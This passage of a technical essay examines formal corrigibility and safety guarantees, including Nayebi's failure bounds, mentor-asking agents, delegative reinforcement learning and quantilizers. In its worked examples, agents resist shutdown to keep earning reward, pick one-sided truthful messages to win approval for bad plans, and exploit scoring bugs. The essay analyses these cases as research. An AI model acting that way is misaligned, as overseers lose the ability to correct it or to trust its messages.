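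Suppose the agent acts without approval or shuts itself off with probability p. The proof compares it with an agent that waits instead in those cases:

1. Waiting raises the true expected utility by at least pΔ₁.
2. The learned sum can misjudge each of the two policies by ε_model, so it registers a gain of at least pΔ₁ − 2ε_model.
3. No policy beats the agent's by more than ε_ctrl in true utility, so the learned sum registers a gain of at most ε_ctrl + 2ε_model.

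Together these give p ≤ (ε_ctrl + 4ε_model)/Δ₁. The same argument works for lies and side effects, and adding the three probabilities gives

Pr(failure) ≤ C(ε_ctrl + 4ε_model), with C = 1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃

With gaps of 4, 4 and 2, C is 1. Even with perfect planning, the model error must be at most 0.00025 points to keep the failure rate at or below one in a thousand. Total utility runs from −26 to 16, so the learned sum would have to be accurate to about six millionths of its range.

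The proof gives a looser bound than necessary. It measures ε_ctrl on the true utility, so the first step already gives pΔ₁ ≤ ε_ctrl without a model error term. But a planner can only work with the learned utility, so it is more natural to define ε_ctrl as the planner's shortfall on that utility. The argument then gives pΔ₁ ≤ ε_ctrl + 2ε_model.

A further improvement explains why gaps tolerate error so well. The two policies differ only in the cases where the agent would have failed, so errors in all other cases cancel out. With ε_ctrl measured on the learned utility, this gives

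p(Δ₁ − 2ε_model) ≤ ε_ctrl

If the model error is less than half the gap, only planning errors can cause failures, so p must be zero when planning is perfect. In the worked example, a worst-case model error below 1 point therefore cannot cause failures on its own, whereas Nayebi's bound is already vacuous at 0.25.

### Larger weights

Multiplying every weight by ten makes the gaps 40, 40 and 20 and lowers C to 0.1, but this improves the bound tenfold only if the error stays the same size in points, as a fixed rounding error in the planner would. If the error comes from a truthfulness score that is off by 0.01, it grows from 0.05 points at a weight of 5 to 0.5 points at a weight of 50. The error then grows as much as the gaps, and the agent behaves exactly as before.

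If each of the five scores can be off by e, their weighted sum can be off by 26e. Under Nayebi's bound, a one-in-a-thousand failure rate then requires e to be at most about 0.00001. The best possible ratios between the weights would only about double that limit. Under the sharper argument, any e below 1/26, or about 0.04, is small enough if planning is perfect.

Small side effects make the problem harder. If the smallest possible side effect scores −0.01 instead of −1, the weight for low impact must be more than 200 times the weight for the task, and the weights above it must also rise. For example, weights of 604, 402, 401, 400 and 1 keep the smallest gap at 2 points. But total utility now spans 2,814 points instead of 42, so the gap is a much smaller share of the range.

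The February 2026 version of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* offers two remedies. A designer can round every side effect up to the next multiple of a fixed step, so that even the smallest effect incurs a substantial penalty. Or the designer can ignore effects up to a threshold τ and penalize only the excess. This τ is also a tolerance, and it applies to an average. With 20 quantities on the list and τ = 0.05, the agent can reduce one of them from 1 to 0 without penalty, as long as it leaves the other 19 alone. Subtracting τ also doesn't guarantee a gap, since an effect just above τ still incurs only a tiny penalty.

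### Average and worst-case error

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* states in its abstract that the guarantee holds if each utility is "learned to mean-squared error ε". The theorem assumes a limit on the error in every possible history, which is a much stronger condition. Mean-squared error is an average over some collection of cases, usually ones like the training data, so it can be small even if the error in one case is very large.

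Suppose developers test the agent's truthfulness score on a million equally common messages, and the only error is a lie scored as true. This error changes total utility by 10 points, so the mean squared error of total utility is 10² divided by a million, or 0.0001. If the lie persuades the human to approve a plan that earns more task reward than any honest message would, the agent will tell it every time, so its failure rate is 100 percent.

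The agent picks messages by their learned scores, so it favors those whose scores are too high. The average measures how often a mistake would occur if messages were drawn at random, but the agent doesn't choose them that way.

A limit on the average error can still limit the worst-case error if every case is common enough in the data. If each case has a probability of at least q, the worst error is at most √(mean-squared error / q). With q at one in a million, guaranteeing a worst-case error of at most 0.00025 requires a mean-squared error of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ or less. There are far more than a million possible paragraphs, so q would be far smaller in practice.

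If a truthfulness classifier outputs only +1 or −1, its worst-case error is 0 if it is always right and 2 if it ever makes a mistake. At a weight of 5, one mistake adds 10 points of error, which is more than any of the gaps. The theorem then guarantees nothing, however rare the mistake is in testing. Deference is easier, because a computer can check whether the agent waited for approval without a learned classifier.

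### Many rounds

Nayebi extends the result to a game of T rounds, in which the agent maximizes the discounted sum of all five utilities and may also create other agents, which inherit its values. An action can now affect later rewards, so each gap must exceed the most that those rewards could change:

Δⱼ > ε₀ = 2B_max · γ/(1 − γ)

Here B_max is α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅, the largest possible reward in one round.

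According to the appendix, suitable weights exist for any discount factor γ below 1/3 when c_min = −1. But the appendix checks each condition separately, and the required order of the weights makes the conditions harder to meet together. Δ₃ is smaller than α₄, and every weight ranked above α₄ is larger than α₄, so B_max is more than 4α₄. This alone requires γ to be below 1/9. To keep Δ₁ large enough as well, it is best to set α₁ to about 2α₄. B_max is then about 5α₄, which lowers the limit on γ to 1/11. For the weights in the worked example, the limit is 1/27.

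At γ = 1/11, the next round counts 9 percent as much as the present one and the round after that less than 1 percent, so the agent hardly plans ahead. For larger discount factors, the appendix recommends clipping the rewards. But clipping them to between −K and K also limits the gaps to 2K, while later rewards can change by up to 2Kγ/(1 − γ). When γ is 1/2 or more, no gap can be large enough to exceed that second limit.

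The condition guards against an agent resisting shutdown so that it can keep earning its reward for deferring to humans. Take the weights from the worked example, and suppose the agent earns no deference points once it is off. It expects the human to switch it off if it waits, but one unapproved action would keep it running permanently. By taking that action, the agent loses 20 points for deference and at most 10 more for switch access and side effects. It then earns 10 points for deference in every later round, a discounted total of 90 points at γ = 0.9. The agent therefore acts without approval, as it would at any γ above 3/4.

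The failure bound for the whole game is

Pr(failure) ≤ (ε_ctrl + 4ε_model/(1 − γ)) · C_Δ · (1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γᵀ⁻¹)

where C_Δ is like C but with ε₀ subtracted from each gap. The last factor grows quickly with the number of rounds. Since γ must be below 1/11, the factor is always larger than these values:

| Rounds (T) | Horizon factor at γ = 1/11 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 12 |
| 3 | 133 |
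| 5 | 16,105 |
| 10 | 2.6 billion |

At γ = 0.09, which the margin condition permits, ten rounds give a factor of about 2.8 billion. A smaller γ makes the gaps easier to achieve but increases the factor.

A factor of this kind is unavoidable for planning errors, because the theorem discounts the planner's shortfall back to the start of the game. At γ = 0.09, a failure that loses 4 points in the tenth round lowers the discounted total by about 1.5 billionths of a point. A planner within two billionths of a point of optimal can therefore be certain to fail in that round. Mailath and his coauthors address late mistakes by measuring the loss at the moment of decision, which would help here too.

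The bound on the failure probability grows linearly with the size of these errors but exponentially with the number of rounds. In *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, a post summarizing his results, Nayebi describes the growth as linear rather than exponential, which is true only for the size of the errors.

The theorem also covers gradual loss of control, which Nayebi models as a meter that runs from 0, for full human control, to 1. If the agent commits none of the failures above, the probability that the meter ever exceeds a level λ over T rounds is at most exp(−λ²/2T). Even for λ close to 1, this bound is about 61 percent for one round and 95 percent for ten. Nayebi says the bound stays below 100 percent, but it gives almost no assurance.

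### Benefit over many rounds

The last part of the theorem compares the human's total utility with the utility from immediate shutdown. Let g be the lowest expected task utility in any round without a safety failure. The theorem guarantees a net benefit if the combined error is at most a fraction whose numerator is a positive multiple of g − B. Nayebi notes that this requires g to be at least B.

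Task utility never exceeds B, so g can't either. If g is below B, the allowed error is negative, and no agent qualifies. If g equals B, the allowed error is zero. The guarantee therefore covers only an agent that makes no errors and achieves the highest possible task utility in every safe round. The February 2026 version has the same condition, margins and horizon factor.

The problem arises because the proof allows for shutdown being worth B in every round. If shutdown is worth zero, the same reasoning guarantees a net benefit as long as the failure probability is at most g/(B + g), which is one third when B = 1 and g = 0.5. This would make the guarantee usable, but applying it would still require a bound on the failure probability that stays small over many rounds.

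### Objections and limits

A reader of Nayebi's post objected that lexicographic agents are hard to build, because an agent whose actions can affect its first priority at all, even with a tiny probability, will in practice ignore everything else. The reader thought a lexicographic agent would have to be myopic, meaning it considers only the near future, and certain about the effects of its actions within that time.

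Nayebi replied that his four safety utilities each apply to a single step. The agent satisfies deference in each round just by waiting, and only the task utility covers a long horizon. The reader agreed that the formalism works if the safety utilities are single-step, but thought it would be hard to train a real AI system to be myopic in this way.

The reply describes a better design than the one in the theorem, which adds up all five utilities over time. If the agent applied the safety utilities only to the current round, later rewards would come from the task alone. At γ = 0.99 with B = α₅ = 1, the discounted total of those rewards could change by at most 198 points, so gaps larger than 198 would be enough. The agent would also no longer have a reason to avoid shutdown in order to earn deference points in future rounds.

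Soares and colleagues had earlier objected to adding penalties for deception. An agent that still benefits from deceiving people will look for ways to influence them that don't meet the definition of deception, and they thought it unwise to run such a search even if it was likely to fail. Nayebi's agent could still influence people this way to some extent. Among the truthful messages with the least impact, it picks the one that leads to the highest expected task utility, given how the human will respond. That message helps the human decide well if the task utility is accurate, but with a flawed utility the agent may pick true but one-sided messages that win approval for a bad plan. Nayebi answers that the low-impact utility blocks misleading messages that lead to irreversible outcomes, but this doesn't address misleading messages whose outcomes are reversible.

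Nayebi also proves that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. He then argues that checking a limited number of steps is feasible. He defines an agent as safe only if the probability of a violation within those steps is exactly zero. But the test in the appendix runs the agent repeatedly and passes it if the estimated rate of violations is below one quarter. An agent with a 10 percent chance of a violation would usually pass, so the test has a much larger tolerance than the definition.

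In the paper's first version (July 2025), Nayebi called the framework implementable and suggested ways to compute each utility for current language models. He noted that the available measures of honesty and side effects worked for chats of about 4,000 tokens, but that agents working for hours with tools would need richer data. He also suggested enlarging the gaps automatically as γ approaches 1, though the margin condition rules this out for the theorem as it stands. In the later version, he writes that the results are not a ready-made solution for current language models. He presents the framework as a guide to what developers should estimate, and the bound as a way to set tolerances for a particular use.

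### Other ways to relax the requirement

Some researchers have looked for corrigibility in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), where an agent tries to help a human whose values it has to infer. If the human is rational, an order to stop is good evidence that stopping is best, so the agent obeys. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* examines three assumptions behind this result: that the game happens only once, that the human is rational, and that human feedback is free. Small changes to these assumptions can make the agent resist. The post also describes nearly corrigible behavior that might still prevent the worst outcomes, and calls for "loose" definitions that treat corrigibility as a matter of degree.

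In an interview presented by Wilbin, Max Harms instead proposes training AI systems to be corrigible and to have no other goal, not even harmlessness. He argues that when corrigibility is only a constraint on another goal, that goal gives the system reasons to resist shutdown. In Nayebi's framework, this would mean removing the task utility, so the gaps would no longer have to outweigh it. The system would then be useful only through obedience. Errors in what it had learned about obedience would still matter, and it would have no separate safety goal to compensate for them.

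*Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2025) proposes to deal with the problem of the finely tuned shutdown reward by using agents that have preferences between runs of the same length but not between runs of different lengths. These preferences are incomplete, so no single utility function can represent them.

Having no preference between runs of different lengths differs from being indifferent between them. If a robot values shutting down and carrying on at exactly 100 points each, raising the value of carrying on to 101 gives it a reason to avoid shutdown. If it instead has no preference between runs of different lengths, the extra point makes it prefer that long run to other long runs, but not to a short one, so the designer doesn't need to match the two values. The no-preference rule covers only choices between definite runs, and agents in the real world have to choose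 between actions with uncertain results. Those choices require a further principle, and a trained agent would follow both the rule and the principle only approximately.

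## Regret bounds and errors that cannot be undone

Nayebi's failure bound becomes useless after a few rounds. Regret bounds suit long runs better, because sublinear regret means the average loss per step approaches zero. That is a good guarantee for an agent that recommends films, where the worst mistake is a bad recommendation, but it can be nearly worthless for an agent that might make an irreversible mistake.

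### Average risk and total risk

Suppose an agent's risk of causing a catastrophe exceeds a careful human's by an average of 1/√T per step over a run of T steps. The average goes to zero as T grows, so the agent meets the sublinear standard. At T = 1,000,000 the average is only 0.001, but the excess risk summed over all steps is 1,000, and disaster is almost certain. Over 100 million steps, the average falls to 0.0001 but the total rises to 10,000.

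The table compares three rates over a million steps, with the risk spread evenly and the human's own risk left out.

| Average excess risk per step | Value | Total | Chance of no catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√T | 0.001 | 1,000 | less than 1 in 10⁴³⁴ |
| 1/T | 0.000001 | 1 | 37 percent |
| 1/T^1.25 | 0.00000003 | 0.03 | 97 percent |

The chance of catastrophe goes to zero only if the total does, so the average has to fall faster than 1/T.

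A sublinear bound on lost reward gives some protection, because an agent that ruins itself early keeps losing reward for the rest of the run. Suppose the best policy earns 1 point per step, a ruined agent earns nothing, and regret is at most T^0.75, or about 31,600 points over a million steps. The bound then limits the risk of ruin on the first step to about 3.2 percent, but it allows the agent to ruin itself with certainty 31,000 steps before the end, because that loses only 31,000 points.

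### Heaven or Hell

In *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and Russell (2025) describe a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two buttons. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which.

Suppose Heaven gives 1 point per step and Hell gives none. Over T steps, an agent that presses the left button with probability p expects to lose (1 − p)T points if Heaven is on the left and pT points if it is on the right. One of these is at least T/2, so no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret. Better exploration wouldn't help, because the agent can learn which button leads to Heaven only by pressing one, and it can't undo that choice.

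In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) gives a similar example and calls a state a trap if reaching it forces regret to grow at least linearly. Most reinforcement learning theory avoids the problem of traps by making one of three assumptions.

Many researchers assume resets, meaning that the environment returns to its starting state after each episode. The agent can then try both buttons, spend one episode in Hell and choose Heaven from then on. This assumption suits a simulator, but in the real world nobody can reverse a death or, as Plaut and colleagues point out, undo a robotic vehicle's crash. Kosoy adds that algorithms with guarantees of this kind, if they cover a general enough class of environments, eventually enter every trap they encounter because they explore at random.

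Other work on regret bounds assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it can recover from every error. This assumption excludes the environments where safety matters most.

The least obvious way to avoid this problem is to measure regret only from the agent's current state. This measure compares each action with what a better policy would do in the same state, and ignores better states the agent could have reached earlier. After the agent presses the button for Hell, all its actions are equally bad, so it has no further regret. Over a million steps, it loses a million points compared with an agent in Heaven, but its regret by this measure is at most 1. Plaut and colleagues note that an agent that immediately destroys itself also succeeds by this measure.

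Requiring near-optimality from every state made the definition of an ε-optimal policy stricter because that definition applies the same ε to each decision, so a single fatal choice violates it. But here, researchers scale the loss at each step to at most 1 and add up the losses, so one fatal choice hardly affects a total that may grow into the thousands.

Prior knowledge can also keep an agent safe, but it may not be enough for high reward. Plaut and colleagues add a third button, which keeps the agent where it is and gives no reward. An agent that knows this button is safe can press it forever, but it can't find out which of the other buttons leads to Heaven, so its regret grows by one point at every step. To do better, it needs help from someone who knows which button that is.

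### Asking a mentor

In Plaut and colleagues' model, the agent runs for T steps without resets. At each step it can act on its own or ask a mentor, who shows what he would do in that state. The agent must meet three requirements as T grows.

| Quantity | Compared with | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Excess risk of catastrophe | The mentor's action in each state the agent reaches | The total goes to zero |
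| Lost reward | The mentor's own run from the same starting state | The average per step goes to zero |
| Questions to the mentor | None | The share of steps goes to zero |

Let μₜ(s, a) be the probability that action a avoids catastrophe in state s at step t, given that none has happened yet. If the mentor's action is π^m(s), the total excess risk is the expected value of

Σₜ [ μₜ(sₜ, π^m(sₜ)) − μₜ(sₜ, aₜ) ]

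If this total is 0.03, the agent's chance of finishing the run without a catastrophe is at most 3 percentage points lower than it would be with the mentor's actions in the same states. The agent never observes μ, just as people see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

The sum compares the agent with the mentor in the states the agent itself reaches, as does the measure that does not penalize self-destruction. This is harmless here because a single fatal step can add as much as 1 to the sum, so a total close to zero rules out such a step.

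The sum of risks can go to zero as the planned length of the run, T, grows, because the agent uses T to set its level of caution at the start. An agent built to run for a million steps is more careful on its first step than one built to run for a thousand.

### Local generalization

The agent can't ask about every state, so it has to apply old advice to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume that this is safe when the situations are similar. For any two states s and s′,

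| μₜ(s, π^m(s)) − μₜ(s, π^m(s′)) | ≤ L · ‖s − s′‖

Local generalization means that if the agent, in state s, does what the mentor would do in s′, safety changes by at most the distance between the two states times a constant L. For example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If L is 0.2 per millimetre, treating the larger spot like the smaller one changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.02.

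If the risk jumps at exactly 3 mm, the two spots are not really similar, and a good numerical description of the states would place them far apart. The agent only needs to judge how far the present state is from earlier ones, and can do so without knowing L or having the full description. But a designer needs L to quantify the risk. Without some assumption of this kind, no algorithm can avoid catastrophe in this model, even when the mentor's policy comes from a simple class.

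A later version of the paper, with Zhu as an additional author, gives this procedure:

1. The agent asks the mentor at randomly chosen steps and trains a learner to predict his actions.
2. At each step, the learner predicts what the mentor would do.
3. If the agent has stored a state within distance ε of the present one in which the mentor took the predicted action, it follows the prediction.
4. Otherwise it asks, does what the mentor does, and stores the answer.

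Here ε is a distance between states. A wrong prediction can add at most L · ε to the total risk, because the agent follows it only near a state where the mentor took that same action. If the learner makes R wrong predictions on average, the total excess risk is at most L · ε · R. R may grow with the run length T, but the agent uses a smaller ε for longer runs, and ε shrinks faster than R grows.

Plaut and colleagues describe each state with n numbers and set ε to T^(−1/(n+1)). As the run length T grows, the bounds on the total excess risk and on the share of steps where the agent asks a question both shrink in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)), ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. The table shows how long the run must be for T^(−1/(2n+2)) to become small.

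| Numbers per state (n) | Steps until the factor is 0.1 | Steps until the factor is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 100 million |
| 2 | 1 million | 1 trillion |
| 10 | 10²² | 10⁴⁴ |
| 100 | 10²⁰² | 10⁴⁰⁴ |

A camera image consists of at least thousands of numbers. Unless somebody finds a much shorter description that preserves local generalization, the bound is vacuous for any possible run. The bound on questions also includes the diameter of the region the agent visits, raised to the power n, which is a factor of 1,024 for a diameter of 2 and n = 10.

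The mentor's policy must also come from a class with finite VC dimension or finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure for cases where an adversary may choose the inputs. If only the VC dimension is finite, the environment must be random enough that the next state is never concentrated on a single point.

Plaut and colleagues write that standard "doubling" methods remove the need to know T in advance. These methods run the algorithm for a short planned length, then for twice that length, and so on. Doubling works for the share of questions but not for the total risk, because later caution can't remove the risk taken in the first run. With n = 1 and a first run of 10,000 steps, the factors for successive runs are 0.1, 0.084, 0.071 and so on, which add up to about 0.63. A longer first run makes the sum smaller, but no fixed length brings it to zero.

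### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

Avoiding catastrophe doesn't guarantee reward in general, since a self-driving car that never leaves the garage is safe but useless. But Plaut and colleagues prove that any algorithm that meets their safety requirement also has sublinear reward regret.

The proof relies on the agent never observing which outcomes are catastrophic. Its behavior therefore can't depend on μ, so the safety guarantee has to hold for every μ that satisfies local generalization. One such μ is the probability that the next state is in X, where X can be any set of states, such as those in which the car has reached its customer. For this μ, failing to reach the customer is the "catastrophe", so the guarantee means that the agent reaches X almost as reliably as the mentor's actions would, which rules out leaving the car in the garage.

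If the total excess risk is at most ρ for every μ, then at any time, the agent's probability of being in a given set of states is at most ρ below the mentor's. With rewards between 0 and 1, being in worse states costs the agent at most ρ points per step. The proof then sets μ equal to the reward itself, which shows that choosing worse actions in the same states costs at most ρ in total. Together,

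reward regret ≤ (T + 1) · ρ

With ρ = 0.03 and a million steps, the agent loses at most about 30,000 points. If ρ stayed at 0.03 for longer runs, the bound would allow a 3 percent loss at any length, which is linear regret. For this argument to show that the average loss of reward goes to zero, the total risk must therefore go to zero too. If ρ grew like √T, the bound would be vacuous because it would exceed all the reward available.

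The agent doesn't need to observe rewards either, since it learns everything from the mentor, but the guarantee compares it only with the mentor. If the mentor causes an accident on one trip in a thousand, an agent that does the same has no excess risk. If the mentor earns half of the possible reward, an agent that earns the same has no regret.

Plaut and colleagues write the requirement on reward as

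lim(T→∞) sup R_T / T = 0

where R_T is the regret over T steps and the supremum, "sup", is the worst case over environments and mentors. The order matters, as it did for the delivery robot whose daily loss went to zero in every city but took longer in larger ones. If the limit came first, that robot would pass. With the supremum inside the limit, one bound has to cover every environment at each T, so the robot fails.

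The bounds depend on L and the dimension of the mentor's policy class, so a single numerical bound doesn't cover every environment, only environments and mentors that share upper limits on both quantities.

### Delegating to an imperfect advisor

A mentor may be safe without being very good. Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning lets an agent do much better than such a person. At each step, the agent either acts or delegates to an advisor, who acts in its place. Kosoy calls the advisor ε-sane if two conditions hold in every state:

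- The advisor never takes an action that destroys long-run value, so he never enters a trap.
- He takes an action that is optimal in the long run with probability greater than ε.

This ε is a minimum probability of good advice, so a larger value makes the requirement stricter. Any positive value is enough, but the tolerance for traps is exactly zero.

Suppose ten slot machines are all safe but have different payouts, and the advisor picks one at random. He is ε-sane for any ε below 0.1. An agent that always delegates would do no better than chance. Kosoy measures regret against the best possible policy, so her agent has to find the best machine.

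The agent starts with N hypotheses, each describing how the environment might work and how the advisor might behave in it. The agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and follows the policy that would be best if it were true. It picks again after a fixed number of steps. Before each action, the agent checks the hypotheses it hasn't ruled out. If any of them implies that the advisor would never take the action in that state, the agent delegates to the advisor. An action that the advisor might take is safe, because he never enters a trap.

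Each delegation tends to reveal something about which hypothesis is true, so the agent needs only a limited number of delegations. The agent also discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold η. Otherwise, a very unlikely hypothesis could keep it delegating. But the agent may discard the true hypothesis, and then it could enter a trap. With N hypotheses, the probability of discarding the true one is at most about Nη. For ten hypotheses and η = 0.001, this bound is about 1 percent.

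Kosoy expresses regret as a share of the largest possible discounted return. For γ close enough to 1, it is less than

C · [ N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + A) · (τ + 1) · (1 − γ) ]^(1/4)

where A is the number of actions, τ measures how much reward a nonfatal mistake can cost, and C is a constant that she doesn't specify. As γ approaches 1, the agent looks further ahead and the bound goes to zero. The number of delegations grows like (1 − γ)^(−1/4). If the effective horizon becomes 10,000 times as long, the bound on regret falls to a tenth and the agent delegates about ten times as often, which is a much smaller share of its steps.

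The constants are so large that with ten hypotheses, ten actions, ε = 0.01, τ = 9 and C = 1, the bound is vacuous until the effective horizon exceeds 2.5 billion steps. With 100 hypotheses, the horizon must be two million times longer. The theorem holds for every positive ε, but weaker advice requires a longer horizon before the bound is informative. Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.001 makes the required horizon about nine times as long.

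### What Kosoy's bound proves

Plaut and colleagues at first denied that this was a no-regret guarantee. They said it describes how regret depends on the discount factor, not how regret changes over time, so it doesn't imply that the average regret per step goes to zero. For a fixed γ they have a point. At γ = 0.9999, all the steps after step 100,000 make up less than 0.005 percent of the total weight, so the agent could perform terribly from then on without adding much to its discounted regret.

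The algorithm from Plaut and colleagues needs a planned length T, and its guarantee covers nothing after step T. Neither their theorem nor Kosoy's follows one fixed agent through unlimited time. Kosoy uses a different agent for each discount factor γ, with a smaller η as γ approaches 1, while Plaut and colleagues use a different agent for each T, with a smaller ε as T grows. The later version of Plaut and colleagues' paper accepts Kosoy's bound as a no-regret result in terms of γ.

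Their other objection matters more in practice. Kosoy's agent has to update the probabilities of all its hypotheses, which is intractable without strong assumptions, and her proof covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions. Plaut and colleagues need only the number of actions to be finite. The tradeoff is that their agent isn't guaranteed to do better than its mentor.

Another dispute concerns an earlier version of the result, which Kosoy posted on the AI Alignment Forum as *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (2017). In a comment, Michael Cohen pointed to a line in a proof that assumes all states are reachable from the initial state. He thought the result applied only to ergodic environments, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. That would exclude traps and make the theorem much less interesting.

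The objection seems mistaken, because a trap can be reachable from the initial state even though nothing leads back out of it. The assumption removes only states that the agent could never enter, and these can't affect its performance. Cohen also questioned the post's remark that standard regret bounds apply only when the agent learns in episodes. He was right about this, since some bounds cover a single continuous run in an environment without traps. The 2019 paper states more carefully that most known bounds assume either that the agent learns in episodes or that the environment has no traps.

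The model's assumptions about the advisor are a more serious limit. The 2017 post also allows for "corrupt" states, in which the advisor and the reward signal become unreliable, and assumes that the advisor never enters one from an uncorrupted state. Kosoy calls these requirements unrealistic for humans. She adds that they make the model unsuitable for studying how AI could prevent catastrophes, because the advisor must already be able to avoid every catastrophe without the AI's help.

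### Regret as a definition of alignment

Kosoy has also considered low regret as a definition of alignment. Under this definition, an aligned AI would achieve nearly the best result for its user, judged by the user's own preferences and beliefs. She thinks this works if the AI's hypotheses include an accurate model of the user. If the user is too complex for the AI to model, that assumption fails and the regret bound guarantees nothing.

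A weaker AI could therefore be more dangerous than a stronger one. It might understand its user well enough to exploit some of the user's beliefs and be powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, but not know enough to see that it shouldn't.

Kosoy proposes a separate requirement for such cases, which she calls low dangerousness. It compares the AI with a baseline, such as doing nothing. In both cases, the best possible policy takes over when some chosen future event S happens. Dangerousness is the expected utility with the baseline in charge until S, minus the expected utility with the AI in charge until S. If the expected utility is 90 with the baseline and 70 with the AI, the AI's dangerousness is 20. If dangerousness is zero or below, running the AI is expected to be no worse than following the baseline.

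The event S matters because an AI could destroy future opportunities without damaging anything in the present. For example, it might use up a rare material that nobody needs today but that a better AI could use next year to cure a disease. This loss shows up only if the comparison includes what the better AI could have achieved.

The measure also gives a rough form of corrigibility, with a tolerance in units of utility. Suppose the baseline is to comply with a shutdown request, and each hour of delay lowers the user's utility by 1 point. If the permitted dangerousness is 5, the AI may delay shutdown for up to five hours, and it may not cause its user an irreversible loss of more than 5 points.

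An AI could keep dangerousness low without an accurate model of its user by following the baseline whenever it isn't sure an action is safe. But Kosoy acknowledges that the requirement may be impossible to meet if people need to hear arguments and rebuttals before they can judge a plan. The AI could learn how its user answers a question, but in the worst case it couldn't establish that no rebuttal would change the answer.

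### What low regret requires an agent to know

Berdoz and Wattenhofer showed that an accurate enough world model makes near-optimal decisions possible. Other work addresses the reverse question of how accurate an agent's model must be if its regret is low.

Suppose a robot can take a bridge or a road. The bridge is worth 100 points if it is open, which has probability q, and nothing if it is closed. The road is always worth c points. The bridge is the better choice when 100q is above c, and the road is better when it is below. If the robot always makes the better choice, an observer can work out q by varying c and watching where the robot switches. If the robot's regret is instead at most δ points in every choice, it can choose wrongly only when the two options are within δ points of each other, so the observer's estimate of q is off by at most δ/100. The estimate is within 0.01 of q at δ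 = 1 and within 0.05 at δ = 5.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves that an agent that performs well under many changes to its environment must have learned a causal model, meaning one that predicts the effects of interventions. The proof finds interventions that force the agent to switch decisions and uses them to recover the model. The result weakens gradually as regret rises above zero, which matters because no real agent achieves zero regret. When regret is small compared with the best expected utility, the bound on the error in the recovered model grows approximately linearly with regret.

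*General agents contain world models* (2025) also considers the length of the agent's goals. Suppose a gate is open 52 percent of the time, and a robot has to bet on whether it will be open on more than half of its visits. Over 11 visits, the right bet wins about 55 percent of the time and the wrong one about 45 percent, so an agent allowed to fall 30 percentage points short of the best success rate could choose either. Over 10,001 visits, the right bet wins more than 99.99 percent of the time, so an agent with the same tolerance has to know that the gate is open more often than not. A fixed tolerance for failure therefore requires more accurate knowledge as goals get longer.

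The theorem in that paper requires a limit on regret for every goal, but the agent in the experiments never satisfied a useful one. At every goal length and amount of training data tested, it had the maximum regret of 1 on some goals, which made the theorem's bound on the model error trivial. The experiments therefore measured average regret over a set of goals and the average error in the transition probabilities recovered from the agent's behavior. The average error still fell as goals got longer, at a rate similar to the one the theorem gives for a worst-case limit.

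An average was therefore enough to show that the agent knew its environment well, but not that it was reliable, since it failed completely at some of its goals.

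## Tolerances built into the agent

Most of the tolerances above describe how far an agent may fall short while trying to do its best. A designer who doesn't trust the optimum can also build a tolerance into the agent, so that it deliberately stops optimizing at a chosen point or hands control to a person when it is unsure.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent of this kind called the quantilizer. Its designer supplies a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action under some trusted pattern of behavior. MIRI's announcement of Taylor's work, *New paper* (2015), uses the example of the probability that a human would take the action.

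The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the best fraction q of the base distribution and picks at random from that fraction. At q = 1 it imitates the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it turns into a maximizer that chooses only among actions the base distribution would sometimes take.

Write D(a) for the base probability of action a and Q(a) for the quantilizer's. Actions below the cutoff drop to zero. Those above it keep their relative probabilities but grow by a factor of 1/q, so that they add up to 1. An action that straddles the cutoff grows by less. Therefore

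Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action a

Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) · expected cost of the base

At q = 0.01, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 100 times the base's, and the designer doesn't need to know what the cost is for this bound to hold. If the base causes a disaster once in a million decisions, the quantilizer causes one at most once in 10,000. It reaches that limit if every disastrous action ranks in the top 1 percent.

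Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected utility. Each action's probability can be at most 1/q times its probability under the base distribution, because otherwise a cost function that is nonzero only on that action would violate the guarantee. A quantilizer maximizes expected utility within these limits by giving each action its maximum probability, starting with the highest-ranked, until the total reaches 1.

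A satisficer, which accepts any action above some level of utility, has no such protection, because building a maximizer to do the work is one good way to get enough utility. MIRI argues that a quantilizer can avoid this if building a maximizer is very unlikely under the base distribution. But if human programmers would build one once in a thousand tries, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may do so up to one time in ten. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems that arise when an agent is part of the world it acts on, adds that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its own method when it improves itself or builds another agent.

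A simpler rule gives the same ceiling. The agent draws N actions from the base and takes the best one, so no action becomes more than N times as likely as it was under the base. With N = 100, the cost guarantee matches that of q = 0.01. Drawing a hundred actions is easy, but the rule becomes impractical if N has to be very large, such as a trillion.

### Setting q

*Embedded Agency* gives a formula for choosing the fraction q. Suppose that under the base distribution, the agent's utility function overestimates the true value of an action by c points on average. The quantilizer then overestimates by at most c/q points on average, so a designer who can accept an average error of r points sets q = c/r.

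Suppose a delivery robot imitates human couriers, whose deliveries get scores spread evenly between 0 and 100. One delivery in 10,000 exploits a bug in the scoring software. It scores 200 but loses the owner 5,000 points. Every other score is accurate.

| q | Chance of the exploit | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 50.0 | 49.5 |
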